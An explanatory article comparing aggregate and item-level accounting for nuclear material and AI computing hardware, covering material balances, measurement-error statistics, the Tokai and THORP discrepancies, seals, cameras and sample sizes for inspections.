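# Aggregate and item-level accounting in the control of nuclear material, dual-use goods and AI computing

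## What do aggregate and item-level accounting mean?

Governments and international bodies keep accounts of goods that could do great harm in the wrong hands, among them plutonium, enriched uranium, strong radioactive sources, certain chemicals and, more recently, the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence. Many of these are dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Uranium, for example, fuels power stations and, when highly enriched, can be made into bombs. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, applied similar reasoning to computing in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), when it placed new controls on advanced chips and supercomputers and cited China's military modernisation as a reason. The worry in all these cases is diversion, which means moving a controlled good from its declared use,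 holder or place to another.

Aggregate accounting records totals of what entered, what left and what remains. Item-level accounting follows each identified unit from one holder or place to the next. A bank balance is an aggregate account, since the bank does not track which banknotes belong to which customer, while a land register is an item-level one. The *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compares nuclear accounts to financial accounts and stock control, but also warns of vast differences.

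### A warehouse and a tank

An inspector might visit both a tank of plutonium in solution and a warehouse of 1,000 servers, each with its own number on a plate.

An inspector in a warehouse that should hold 1,000 servers can count them, which is aggregate accounting, and then compare their identification plates with a list, which is item-level accounting. If server 0417 is missing, the comparison tells her which one it is, and the list may also name whoever last signed for it.

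For the tank, she can only calculate a total. She measures the volume of liquid, has a laboratory find the concentration of plutonium in a sample, and multiplies the two. The result is a mass, say 12 kilograms, with some error. If half a kilogram leaves the tank, nobody can usefully say which half kilogram it was, because no part of the liquid was ever given an identity.

The IAEA, whose inspectors verify that states do not turn civil nuclear material into weapons, makes the same distinction in its glossary for them (IAEA, 2022). An item is an individually identifiable unit, such as a fuel assembly (a bundle of fuel rods that stays together in the reactor), a single plate or a drum. Bulk material is loose material, such as a liquid, gas or powder, that has to be measured because it cannot be counted.

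Whether something is an item depends partly on the bookkeeping as well as its physical form. Fuel pellets are small solid pieces that could be counted, but the glossary classes them as bulk material when the accounts do not identify each pellet. A drum of loose powder, by contrast, can be treated as an item because the drum is identifiable. As long as the drum stays intact, the accountant can carry forward the last measurement of its contents.

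A batch is a level between the item and the total. It is a portion of material described by one set of measurements or specifications. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose definition matches the IAEA's almost word for word, also specifies that a batch is handled as a unit for accounting and may be loose material or several separate items. A batch's name is a weaker identifier than a serial number, because IAEA rules allow a plant operator to restructure or rename batches and report the change. The total for the area stays the same when this happens.

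### Closing a balance

Aggregate accounting of physical goods rests on the conservation of matter, as the IAEA (1985) put it in a booklet on safeguards, its system of inspections and accounts. Draw a line around an area and measure everything that crosses the line. What was there at the start, plus what came in, minus what went out, ought to be there at the end. (In a reactor the accountant must also allow for material that the nuclear reactions create or destroy.) The equation is:

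material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The usual abbreviation for the left-hand side is MUF. The first three terms on the right give the book inventory, the amount that should be present according to the records. The closing stock comes from a physical inventory, which means that people go and look. Here is one year in each building, with invented figures:

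| | Tank (kg of plutonium) | Warehouse (servers) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 12.0 | 1,000 |
| Receipts | + 30.0 | + 200 |
| Shipments | − 32.0 | − 150 |
| Book inventory | 10.0 | 1,050 |
| Found at closing | 9.8 | 1,049 |
| Unaccounted for | 0.2 | 1 |

For an area that holds only items, the IAEA expects a difference of zero, so the missing server needs an explanation even though it is less than a thousandth of the stock. For bulk material, the agency expects some difference every time because no measurement is exact, so the 0.2 kilograms of plutonium may be a theft or may be only measurement error.

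The size of the gap in the tank also matters. The IAEA measures amounts of nuclear material against the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make one nuclear explosive device, after allowing for losses in the process. A significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The gap is a fortieth of a significant quantity.

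A gap is a reason to look further, but it does not prove wrongdoing. According to the IAEA booklet, anomalies generally have innocent causes, such as a recording error or a faulty measurement.

### What a balance leaves out

A balance gives one number for a whole area. An inspector can tell from it that something is missing and roughly how much, but not which unit it was, who took it or where it went. In the warehouse, the list of plates immediately shows which unit is missing. Finding out who took it and where it went requires records that follow units after they leave the warehouse.

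A worse problem is that a balance can close while goods are missing. If someone replaces ten servers with empty cases, the count is still 1,050 and the difference is zero. The IAEA plans for this in nuclear plants. Its glossary lists ways of hiding a diversion, including using dummy fuel assemblies and borrowing material from another site during an inspection.

Checking the number on each server's plate against a list would expose borrowed servers, but not a fake with a copied plate or a real server with its internal parts removed. For the same reason, inspectors at nuclear plants that hold only items count them and read their labels, but also take measurements that leave the items undamaged and check that they are still intact. Tamper-indicating seals help with checking that items are intact. According to the IAEA booklet, such measures help to ensure that nobody counts an item twice, and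 they spare inspectors from remeasuring what they have already verified.

Item-level accounting assumes that each identifying number belongs to the unit recorded under it and that the unit has not changed since someone last examined it. The choice of unit also matters. NVIDIA, the dominant designer of AI chips, sells a server called the DGX H100 that contains eight of its H100 chips. A warehouse with 1,000 of these servers holds 8,000 chips, but even a perfect register of the servers accounts for the chips only if there is reason to think that the cases have stayed closed.

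### Three aims and their records

It is easy to argue about totals and tracking as if they were rival answers to one question. Often they answer different ones.

Detecting a loss requires a closed area, measurements of everything that crosses its boundary and regular stocktaking. Knowing the identity of each item is useful but not essential. International nuclear safeguards mostly aim to detect losses, and the standard agreement refers to the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material to weapons "or for purposes unknown". The IAEA explains that, in practice, this last phrase allows it to raise the alarm without finding out what anyone did with the missing material.

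To cap what a holder has, the accountant must add up everything that one company or country holds or receives, across all its sites and suppliers, in a common unit. This requires knowing who the holder is, but serial numbers hardly matter. One nuclear rule uses this kind of total, although exceeding its limit triggers a report rather than a prohibition. States that have accepted the IAEA's additional protocol, an agreement that gives the agency wider information, must report exports of nuclear-grade graphite for reactor use once they exceed 30 tonnes to any one recipient country in any twelve months. Because the limit applies to a recipient's total over that period rather than to each shipment, an exporter cannot stay below it simply by splitting, that is, by dividing a quantity so that each part falls under the limit.

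Tracing a diverted unit requires a further record that lists the unit's number, the sender, the receiver and the date for each handover. An aggregate total does not help with this. For AI chips, proposals often add location verification, which is any method of confirming that a chip is where its owner says it is.

Anyone with a complete register of units can add up the totals by site or by holder, but nobody can reconstruct the history of a single unit, such as server 0417, from a total. If a unit was never entered in the register, nobody can trace it, and totals calculated from the register will leave it out.

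### Four properties of a good

Which kind of accounting fits a good depends largely on four properties.

The simplest property of a good is whether it is countable, meaning that it comes in separate units that can be numbered. Another is whether its units are interchangeable. One litre from a well-mixed tank does the same work as the next, and one H100 does the same work as another. When units are interchangeable, the total measures what the holder can do, and a thief has no reason to prefer one unit over another.

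A good is divisible if people can split it into parts that remain useful separately or after recombination, which means reassembling them to regain the capability that the control was meant to limit. A good is copyable if someone can take it while leaving the original in place.

That last property causes the most trouble for a balance. Model weights are the numbers that an AI model acquires in training, and whoever has the file and suitable hardware can run the model. A BIS rule of January 2025, now of historical interest only, treated such files as controlled goods by putting the weights of certain advanced "dual-use AI models" under export control alongside chips. But conservation of matter does not apply to information, so if someone copies the file, the opening and closing stocks are both one and the balance shows no difference. Datasets, the collections of text, images or other records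 from which models learn, share this weakness. They also have no natural unit, since part of a dataset is often useful on its own.

| Good | Countable? | Interchangeable? | Divisible? | Copyable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel assembly | Yes | Partly: two of one design differ after time in a reactor | Only by dismantling it | No |
| Plutonium solution | No, only measurable | Yes | Yes, freely | No |
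| AI chip | Yes | Yes, within one model | Not the chip, but many chips can share one task | No |
| Model weights | Files are, but the number of files means little | Yes, copies are identical | Yes, a file can travel in pieces | Yes |
| Dataset | Barely | Partly | Yes | Yes |

Fuel assemblies suit item-level accounting, and reactor operators already keep records of where each one is. Plutonium solution can only be accounted for as a total, at least until someone puts it into containers and seals them. AI chips are harder to classify because they resemble both. They are solid objects that a clerk can number, like fuel assemblies, but they matter because of their combined computing power, just as plutonium matters because of its total quantity.

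### Units for computing power

Totals need a unit, which for plutonium is the kilogram. Chips differ so much in speed that the number of chips is a poor measure of total computing power, and two units have come into use to deal with this.

Total processing performance (TPP) describes a single chip. The legal definition is in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which covers graphics processors, Google-style tensor processors and other chips that can do the arithmetic of AI:

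TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, of multiply-accumulate operations, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The 2 is there because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers being multiplied. Including it keeps a chip from scoring higher merely because it works with shorter, less precise numbers. If a chip has several processing units, its score is the sum of theirs.

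For the H100, NVIDIA advertises 3,958 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut for tables of numbers in which many entries are zero, and a note in the NVIDIA datasheet gives the speed without it as half. BIS counts only the speed without the shortcut. So:

3,958 ÷ 2 = 1,979

1,979 × 8 = 15,832, or about 15,800 TPP

The result is not doubled again, because the advertised figure already counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations. The 16-bit figures give the same answer. NVIDIA lists 1,979 trillion operations, half of that is 989.5, and 989.5 × 16 is again 15,832. If the results for different bit lengths differ, the highest one counts. The H100's TPP is more than three times 4,800, one of the thresholds in the 2023 rule.

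The research group Epoch AI uses the H100-equivalent to measure a stock of chips that includes different models. Its *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed, again without sparsity, by that of an H100 and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. For most chips, using TPP would give much the same ratio, since halving the length of the numbers usually doubles the speed. The world's stock had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by the time Epoch AI published *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, which The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates to January 2026.

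Both units are based on specifications on paper, and Epoch AI calls its own unit an imperfect proxy for real performance. For example, Epoch AI estimated that the amount of work the world's chips could do in running AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6 times in a year. The chips' 8-bit computing capacity, which is what an account in H100-equivalents would have recorded, grew only 2.6 times.

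## How can a plant tell that nuclear material is missing?

A kilogram of plutonium is an easier unit to agree on than an H100-equivalent, but somebody still has to measure the plutonium. Measurement matters most in what the IAEA calls bulk handling facilities, where the material is in acid solution, in powder or gas, or stuck to the inside of a pipe. Reprocessing plants dissolve spent reactor fuel and extract the plutonium that formed inside it. Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that most readily sustains a chain reaction, from about 0.7% in natural uranium to around 4% for a typical power reactor. Fuel fabrication plants turn uranium, or a mixture of uranium and plutonium oxides called MOX, into fuel.

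### From the boundary to the balance

The operator starts by dividing the plant into material balance areas, where material is measured as it enters or leaves. A fuel plant might have one area for finished fuel, which staff can count, and another for powders. A state can also ask for a special area around a step that involves commercial secrets.

Within each area the operator picks key measurement points, where the material is in a measurable form. These include the entrances, exits and stores, and the point where waste leaves. In a reprocessing plant, an important one is the accountancy vessel, a tank in which staff measure the dissolved fuel. Until then, the amount of plutonium in the spent fuel is only an estimate, which engineers can derive from the power the reactor generated. The difference between the sender's figure and the receiver's measurement is called the shipper/receiver difference.

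The operator then records every movement of material for a period, usually a year, and takes a physical inventory at the end. Staff clean out the equipment as far as they can, put the material into forms they can measure, and measure it. At a large plant this takes about a week, including the time to sort out anomalies, according to *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005), a critical review by a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group. The operator then uses the equation given earlier to calculate the material unaccounted for, or MUF, and reports it. Inspectors make their own measurements and compare the plant's records with the state's reports.

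Weighing a drum is quick and accurate, but the weight does not show how much of the powder is plutonium. To find that out, staff can send a sample to a laboratory, which uses up the sample, or measure the radiation from the whole drum. *Nuclear Material Measurement Techniques and Equipment* (Solodov, Ford and colleagues, 2011), a course for safeguards staff, describes the laboratory method as the most accurate but slow and expensive. It works only if the sample resembles the rest of the material, so staff have to stir tanks vigorously and mix powders first. Radiation measurements are quicker and usually less accurate, but practical for sealed drums and for residue that nobody can reach to sample.

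### Judging the gap

Part of the measurement error in the MUF is random. It varies between measurements and tends to cancel out over many of them. The rest is systematic, such as the error from a scale that always reads 0.1% too high, and repeating the measurement does not reduce it.

Statisticians combine the errors in the four terms of the balance into a standard error for the MUF, written σ<sub>MUF</sub>. If the errors are independent of one another, the formula is:

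σ<sub>MUF</sub> = √(σ²<sub>opening</sub> + σ²<sub>receipts</sub> + σ²<sub>shipments</sub> + σ²<sub>closing</sub>)

When nothing is missing and the errors follow a bell curve, the MUF falls within one standard error of zero about two times in three. It can be negative, which means the plant appears to have gained material. The 0.2 kilograms missing from the tank in the earlier example could easily be measurement error if the standard error were 0.3 kilograms, but would be hard to explain that way if it were 0.05. The operator, the state and the IAEA each compare the MUF with its standard error.

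Inspectors also need to know how large a loss they must be able to find, and how soon. The size is the significant quantity, and the deadline depends on how long it would take to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb. The IAEA set out both in the 2001 edition of its glossary:

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to convert into weapon parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, not irradiated | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | One month |
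| Highly enriched uranium, not irradiated | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | One month |
| Either of these in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

The IAEA wrote that the time to detection should roughly match the time to conversion, but even a month is too long for plutonium metal. It also allowed longer deadlines in states where it had concluded there was no undeclared nuclear material or activity. It has since moved towards planning inspections state by state, after analysing how each state could obtain material for a weapon.

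Inspectors can never be certain of catching a loss, so they also need a target probability of detecting one. An outside advisory group to the IAEA recommended a 90–95% chance of detecting a diversion and a false-alarm rate below 5%, according to Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*.

### The smallest loss that a balance can find

These targets determine how small a loss an inspector can reliably detect. If nothing is missing, the MUF scatters around zero in a bell curve. 5% of the curve's area lies more than 1.645 standard errors above zero, so the inspector has to set the alarm at that point to keep false alarms to 5%.

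Now suppose that someone has taken an amount L. The MUF scatters around L instead, with the same spread. For 95% of the results to land above the alarm level, L has to be another 1.645 standard errors higher:

L = 1.645 σ<sub>MUF</sub> + 1.645 σ<sub>MUF</sub> = 3.29 σ<sub>MUF</sub>

So the loss must be about 3.3 standard errors. Accepting a 90% chance of detection lowers the multiple only to 2.9.

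The standard example is the reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in Japan, which its designers meant to handle 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. About 1% of that fuel is plutonium, which makes 8,000 kilograms. For plutonium reprocessing, the IAEA expects a standard error of 1% when the operator closes a balance:

0.01 × 8,000 kg = 80 kg

3.3 × 80 kg = 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities

The alarm itself goes off at 132 kilograms. The chance that an annual balance sets it off depends on the true loss as follows:

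| True loss | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 kg | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 26% |
| 132 kg | 16.5 | 50% |
| 264 kg | 33 | 95% |

In other words, taking enough plutonium for one bomb raises the chance of an alarm from 5% to 6%.

A lower alarm threshold would catch more losses but also raise more false alarms. To catch an 8-kilogram loss 95% of the time in this plant, the alarm would have to sound about 94% of the time when nothing was missing. Lyman argues that safeguards could tolerate more false alarms, just as people have accepted far more sensitive airport screening since the attacks of 11 September 2001. Kuperman and colleagues warn that operators who face frequent false alarms may ignore them or switch the system off. Avoiding these false alarms requires a smaller measurement error, which would have to fall from 1% to 0.03% for one significant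 quantity to stand out in the annual balance.

The same arithmetic is kinder to other plants. Dividing the significant quantity by 3.29 and by the expected error gives the most material that can pass through between two stocktakings before a loss of one significant quantity becomes too small to find reliably:

| Plant | Expected error | Significant quantity | Most material per balance |
|---|---|---|---|
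| Plutonium reprocessing | 1% | 8 kg of plutonium | 243 kg |
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5% | 8 kg of plutonium | 486 kg |
| Uranium fuel fabrication, low-enriched | 0.3% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 7,600 kg |
| Uranium enrichment, low-enriched | 0.2% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 11,400 kg |

On these figures, an enrichment plant could take in about 1,600 tonnes of natural uranium a year and still meet the goal with one annual balance, if the percentages hold for uranium-235 as well as for total uranium. A plant of Rokkasho's size would process its allowance of 243 kilograms in 11 days.

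Even with a good uranium balance, the operator could still bring in undeclared uranium and enrich it to weapons grade. The account would not include that uranium, so the balance could close perfectly.

### Miller's objection

In a 1990 paper, *Are IAEA Safeguards on Bulk-Handling Facilities Effective?*, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued against relying on these balances. In Lyman's account of the argument, Miller calculated that the smallest loss an annual balance at Rokkasho could reliably detect was 246 kilograms, or more than 30 significant quantities. (This is slightly below 264 because it corresponds to a throughput of about 7,500 kilograms rather than 8,000.) The IAEA's goal was to detect a loss of 8 kilograms within a month, which safeguards at large plutonium plants could not do. Miller thought it reasonable to judge safeguards by that goal, both for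 the system's credibility and because strict accounts would deter theft by a plant's own staff.

An inspector would investigate a measured gap of 123 kilograms, half of Lyman's 246 kilograms. A loss of 246 kilograms would almost always produce a gap of at least 123 kilograms. Lyman therefore overstates the problem slightly when he writes that a diversion would have to exceed 246 kilograms before anyone could conclude with 95% certainty that one had happened.

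Hardly anyone disputes the arithmetic. Shirley Johnson, who formerly led the IAEA's safeguards project for Rokkasho, published the same calculation of an 80-kilogram error in 2009. In 2006, as Kuperman and colleagues report, she acknowledged that even an error of 0.7–0.8% would leave the system far from the goal. At 0.7%, the smallest loss inspectors could reliably detect would still be about 185 kilograms.

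The disagreement is over what the goal is for. In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA counted an inspection goal as fully attained when inspectors had completed all the verification activities listed in its criteria for the plant's material and had resolved every anomaly of a significant quantity or more in good time. Inspectors can meet that standard without being able to detect a loss of 8 kilograms from the material balance. For a time the IAEA also used a looser target based on what measurements could achieve, but it later dropped that target. Lyman notes that some people saw the change as a tightening of standards, but suspects that it hid an embarrassing number.

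Miller named three improvements that might change his conclusion: smaller errors in the chemical process, better measurement of the plutonium in waste, and more frequent balances. Lyman (2005) and Kuperman and colleagues (2014) concluded that too little had changed. They cite the IAEA's expected error for reprocessing, which was 1% in both 1990 and 2001.

The figure was also 1% in the 2022 glossary. But the IAEA explains there that it set these values in the 1970s from experience at working plants, so they are little evidence of how well today's instruments perform. The critics' stronger point is that the error would have to fall a long way, since even halving it would leave a detection limit of 132 kilograms.

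### Fast losses and slow ones

More frequent balances, the most promising of Miller's remedies, help much more against one kind of theft than another. In an abrupt diversion, someone removes a significant quantity in a single action. The IAEA also counts the removal of a smaller amount as abrupt if it is a large fraction of the stock. In a protracted diversion, someone takes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over a balance period.

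Near-real-time accountancy aims to shorten the wait for a balance. The operator keeps detailed records of stocks and movements, together with their errors, and makes them available to inspectors almost immediately, so that a balance can close every month or week. Less material passes through in a shorter period, so a 1% error is a smaller number of kilograms:

| Balance closes | Plutonium processed | Standard error at 1% | Smallest reliably detected loss |
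|---|---|---|---|
| Every year | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 264 kg |
| Every month | 667 kg | 6.7 kg | 22 kg |
| Every week | 154 kg | 1.5 kg | 5 kg |

Weekly balances would reveal an abrupt loss of 8 kilograms, as Miller pointed out. They would also produce two or three false alarms a year on average, since each of the 52 tests has a 5% chance of one. If the inspector wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm in the whole year, and the weekly errors are independent, the limit rises to about 7.3 kilograms, still just under one significant quantity.

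These figures include only the error in measuring what flows through the plant. A balance also includes the opening and closing stocks, and the errors in those do not shrink when the period is shorter. A plant cannot carry out a week-long stocktake every week, so the operator has to measure material inside running equipment or, where that is impossible, estimate it.

Suppose the equipment holds 100 kilograms of plutonium (an invented figure) and staff can measure it to within 6%, the uncertainty that Kuperman and colleagues cite for one measuring system at Rokkasho. Each stock measurement then has an error of 6 kilograms. If the two errors are independent, the weekly standard error is 8.6 kilograms and the smallest loss that can be reliably detected is 28 kilograms. Weekly balances would still detect much smaller losses than annual ones, but they would not meet the goal.

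Slow losses are harder to detect. Someone who takes 8 kilograms over a year takes about 150 grams a week, which is a tenth of the standard error of even the ideal weekly balance. The chance of an alarm each week is again about 6%, compared with 5% when nothing is missing.

The plant can add up the weekly results. Each week's closing stock is the next week's opening stock, so the stocks in between cancel out and the sum is the annual balance again. How much this helps depends on the kind of error. If the errors in measuring the flow were purely random, they would partly cancel over 52 weeks. Their sum would have a standard error of only 11 kilograms, which puts the detection limit at about 37 kilograms. If the errors were purely systematic, they would add up to 80 kilograms, and the limit would return to 264 kilograms.

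Real plants have a mixture of both. If a tank gauge at the entrance reads 0.1% too high, 8 kilograms a year appear to go missing, at the same steady rate that slow theft would produce. Balancing the accounts more often does not distinguish the gauge error from theft, but recalibrating the gauge might.

When a loss continues for years, each balance shows only part of it, because each balance starts from what the last stocktaking found. Accountants can correct for this by adding up the MUF over several periods. Random errors should make that running total go up and down, so a steady rise indicates a problem with the measurements, the plant or its staff.

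### Plutonium in the gloveboxes at Tokai

A running total of this kind climbed at a MOX fuel plant in Tokai, Japan. Soon after the plant started up in 1988, its operators noticed plutonium powder sticking inside the gloveboxes, sealed cabinets where workers handle the material through built-in gloves. Accountants call this residue hold-up. The operating company, PNC, worked with Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States on a system to measure the residue by detecting its radiation from outside the gloveboxes, but the results had an uncertainty of about 15%.

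By 1994 the plant's material unaccounted for (MUF) had reached about 69 kilograms, more than eight significant quantities. A plausible innocent explanation was that the missing plutonium was still in the gloveboxes. But the instruments had a measurement error of 15%, or about 10 kilograms out of 69, so even if they measured the full amount in the gloveboxes, the IAEA could not rule out the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb.

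The IAEA wanted PNC to cut the gloveboxes open and measure the contents directly, and PNC resisted. After the Nuclear Control Institute, the Washington group that had published Miller's paper, made the gap public in 1994, the company shut the plant, recovered the material and replaced old gloveboxes at a cost of $100 million. In November 1996 it announced that the MUF was below 10 kilograms. Kuperman and colleagues add that it was still not below one significant quantity. (Lyman wrote the 2005 account and co-wrote the later one, so they are not independent.)

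So most of the plutonium had never left the building. But the case casts doubt on the deadline, because the rules called for inspectors to resolve such an anomaly within a month, and this one took more than two years after it became public.

A separate reprocessing plant at Tokai had a larger discrepancy. In January 2003 Japan acknowledged a gap of 206 kilograms, accumulated since 1977, between the plutonium that should have arrived in spent fuel and the plutonium that staff had measured. That was nearly 3% of all the plutonium the plant had handled. A few months later Japan attributed 106 kilograms to liquid waste, 12 to pieces of fuel cladding and 29 to radioactive decay, which left 59 kilograms unexplained. Lyman doubts that anyone could know those amounts so precisely, because plutonium in waste and cladding is among the hardest to measure.

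Operators can also underestimate the hold-up in a plant that has closed. At a French MOX plant at Cadarache, the operator estimated in 2004 that about 8 kilograms remained in the gloveboxes. By October 2009 the clean-up had recovered 22 kilograms, and the French Atomic Energy Commission thought the total might reach 39. The IAEA now advises operators to remove as much residue as they can before each stocktaking, but acknowledges that some, such as material plated onto the walls of fixed pipes, may come out only when they dismantle the plant.

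### The leak at THORP

THORP, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield in north-west England, lost track of a larger amount in 2004 and 2005. The cause was an accidental leak from a pipe that fed one of its two accountancy vessels. By the time anyone found the leak, 83.4 cubic metres of dissolved fuel had escaped from the pipework. The fuel contained an estimated 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kilograms of plutonium (nearly 24 significant quantities).

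The loss went unnoticed for about eight months. In March 2005 the plant's safeguards department spotted an abnormal shipper/receiver difference, and a month later the company, British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), confirmed the leak. The loss appeared in that difference partly because of where the pipe was. Liquid that escapes on its way into the accountancy vessel is never counted in the plant's measured input, so the loss shows up as a gap between that input and the amount the fuel's sender reported.

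The accountants did better than the safety equipment, some of which was out of order, and Lyman credits them for it. Their success is also consistent with the statistics, since a loss of 190 kilograms in a plant with Rokkasho's 80-kilogram standard error would have about a 77% chance of setting off the year-end alarm. But the goal was to detect losses of such material within one month, both for the IAEA and for Euratom, the European body that was responsible for safeguards at THORP and had access to the operator's accounts.

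In 2001, BNFL and Euratom staff told an IAEA symposium that near-real-time accountancy was "fully operational" at THORP. But after the leak, BNFL said its accounting system was meant to provide overall balances and was not designed to track material in anything close to real time. Lyman calls the earlier claim a bluff, while Kuperman and colleagues call it "exaggerated, at the least". The leak should have been relatively easy to detect, since an accidental loss does not involve falsified records.

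### Cameras, seals and drawings

The IAEA's 2008 handbook describes accounting as the fundamental measure, with containment and surveillance as important complements. Containment means the walls, tanks and containers that limit where material can go, and the seals on them. Surveillance mostly means cameras. At some reprocessing plants, the tanks of plutonium solution have seals, and cameras monitor the spent fuel pool and the transfer of fuel to the machinery that cuts it up.

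The operator's state also gives the IAEA a description of the plant and its equipment, and inspectors verify that the building matches it when the plant is new and periodically afterwards. Diverted plutonium has to leave by some route, so inspectors would question a pipe that is missing from the drawings, however well the material balance closed. At centrifuge plants that declare enrichment of 5% or less, inspectors can also enter the machine halls at short notice to take samples and measurements that check for undeclared enrichment. Johnson wrote that the IAEA required additional measures at Rokkasho because of the size of the measurement error, and that inspectors could carry out many of them during random visits at short notice.

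This is a serious answer to Miller, because a thief would have to defeat the cameras, seals and design checks as well as keep the loss within the measurement error. Its weakness is that inspectors cannot easily tell whether the combination reaches a 95% chance of detection. They can calculate that an annual balance has a 6% chance of revealing an 8-kilogram loss, but they have no comparable formula for how much a camera adds. Kuperman and colleagues point out that cameras and seals cannot cover many parts of a reprocessing plant, with its many pipes, valves and pumps. They also see an opening for tampering at Rokkasho, where the IAEA shares a laboratory with the operator.

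The IAEA also looks for undeclared nuclear activities outside the plant, because a state that diverted plutonium would usually have to process it further somewhere. Where the agency has concluded that a state has no such activities, it may reduce its checks at declared plants. Kuperman and colleagues object that this assumes the IAEA can find every hidden plant and that nobody will take the material to another country. This approach also offers less protection against theft by staff, which national authorities rather than the IAEA are responsible for preventing.

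Cameras and seals work best where material stays put. For automated MOX plants, Zendel (1989), in *Safeguarding Automated Bulk Handling Facilities*, proposed advanced containment and surveillance for the stores at either end and near-real-time accountancy for the process area, where unattended instruments would measure the flow continuously.

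## When can separate items simply be counted?

At most power reactors, nuclear material arrives inside fuel assemblies and, unlike material in a reprocessing plant, normally remains in them, first in the reactor and then in storage. A typical US power reactor has several hundred assemblies, each with its own identity number, according to *Nuclear Material Control and Accounting for Pebble Bed Reactors* (Kovacic, Gibbs and colleagues, 2023).

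The IAEA calls such places item facilities. In 1985 it aimed to detect the loss of one significant quantity there by accounting alone.

### Checking the fuel

Counting the assemblies and comparing their numbers with the operator's list is easy, but testing whether they are really fuel is difficult once they are spent, because spent fuel is dangerously radioactive and sits at the bottom of a pool.

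Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, describes two instruments for this. One is an ultraviolet viewer. Spent fuel makes the water around it glow, most brightly beside the fuel rods, so an inspector looking straight down sees a pattern that a non-fuel object would not produce. If the fuel is too old or too lightly used to glow much, or the water is murky, she can lower the second instrument, a radiation detector in a watertight steel case. For fuel that has cooled for more than four years, she looks for gamma rays from caesium-137, which forms when uranium or plutonium atoms split. The reading should be higher over the assembly than over the gap next to it.

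Inspectors cannot reach the fuel inside a running reactor. Many reactors now run for 18 months between refuellings, so the core may be closed during an annual inspection. The IAEA then relies on a seal that has been in place since the previous inventory check, and verifies the fuel when the operator next opens the core. A US industry standard treats a loaded and closed reactor vessel as a single item.

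Canada's CANDU reactors take on new fuel while they run, so there is no closed core to seal. One set of radiation monitors counts the used fuel bundles as they leave the core, and another counts them as they enter the storage pool.

### Seals

A seal lets the accountant keep using an earlier measurement, and the IAEA's accounting codes show when a figure comes from one. An operator can mark an entry "tagged" if it reuses an earlier measurement from the same area, or "labelled" if it reuses one from another area.

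Inspectors have to check the seal, the container and whatever fastens the seal to it, such as a metal wire. An unbroken seal means little if someone has cut a hole in the back of the drum. Inspectors send some seals to IAEA headquarters for examination and check others on the spot. One electronic type has a fibre-optic loop and records the time whenever anyone opens or closes the loop.

Seals do not stop anyone from opening a container, so their value depends on the response when one is broken. In a 1980 overview, the IAEA wrote that it usually required immediate notification of any evidence that someone had broken or tampered with a seal.

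A seal also cannot keep the contents of reactor fuel constant, because the reactor uses up uranium and produces plutonium. Operators calculate the new amounts with computer models and usually enter them in the accounts when the fuel assembly leaves the core.

### How many items to check

An inspector may be able to check every one of a few hundred fuel assemblies, but if there were 100,000 servers, she would probably have to check a sample. The IAEA's rule for choosing the sample size works for servers as well as for fuel.

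Suppose that a stock contains N items, of which d are missing or false. If the inspector checks n of them at random, any particular item escapes with probability 1 − n/N. The chance that all d bad items escape is roughly that probability multiplied by itself d times:

chance of a miss ≈ (1 − n/N)<sup>d</sup>

She sets this equal to b, the risk of a miss that she is willing to accept, and solves for n:

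n = N × (1 − b<sup>1/d</sup>)

The result is rounded up to a whole number. For a 95% chance of detection, b is 0.05. If 1,000 of the 100,000 servers are missing:

0.05<sup>1/1,000</sup> = 0.99701

100,000 × (1 − 0.99701) = 299, or about 300 checks

The answer changes greatly with the size of the loss:

| Missing or false servers | Share of the stock | Checks for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 30 |
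| 1,000 | 1% | 300 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 2,952 |
| 10 | 0.01% | 25,887 |
| 1 | 0.001% | 95,000 |

Counting takes little work when only large losses matter. Detecting a loss of 1% takes 296 checks in a stock of 10,000 servers and 300 in a stock of a million, so the size of the stock hardly matters if the loss is a fixed share of it. A small team can do this in a morning if each check takes a few minutes. Finding ten missing servers, however, means checking a quarter of the stock.

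Somebody therefore has to decide how large a loss matters before working out how many checks are enough. The IAEA divides the amount it wants to detect by the average amount in each item, and rounds up to get d. It also chooses how likely the checks should be to detect such a loss, commonly 20%, 50% or 90%. Detecting a loss of 1,000 servers at those levels would take 23, 70 and 230 checks respectively.

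### When the rule fails

These numbers hold only if the inspector chooses at random. If staff can predict which servers she will check, they can make sure those are in order. Checking every fifth server is easier to organise, but it makes her choices easier to predict. She should also draw the sample from the operator's list rather than from the racks, because a server missing from the racks can still be picked from the list.

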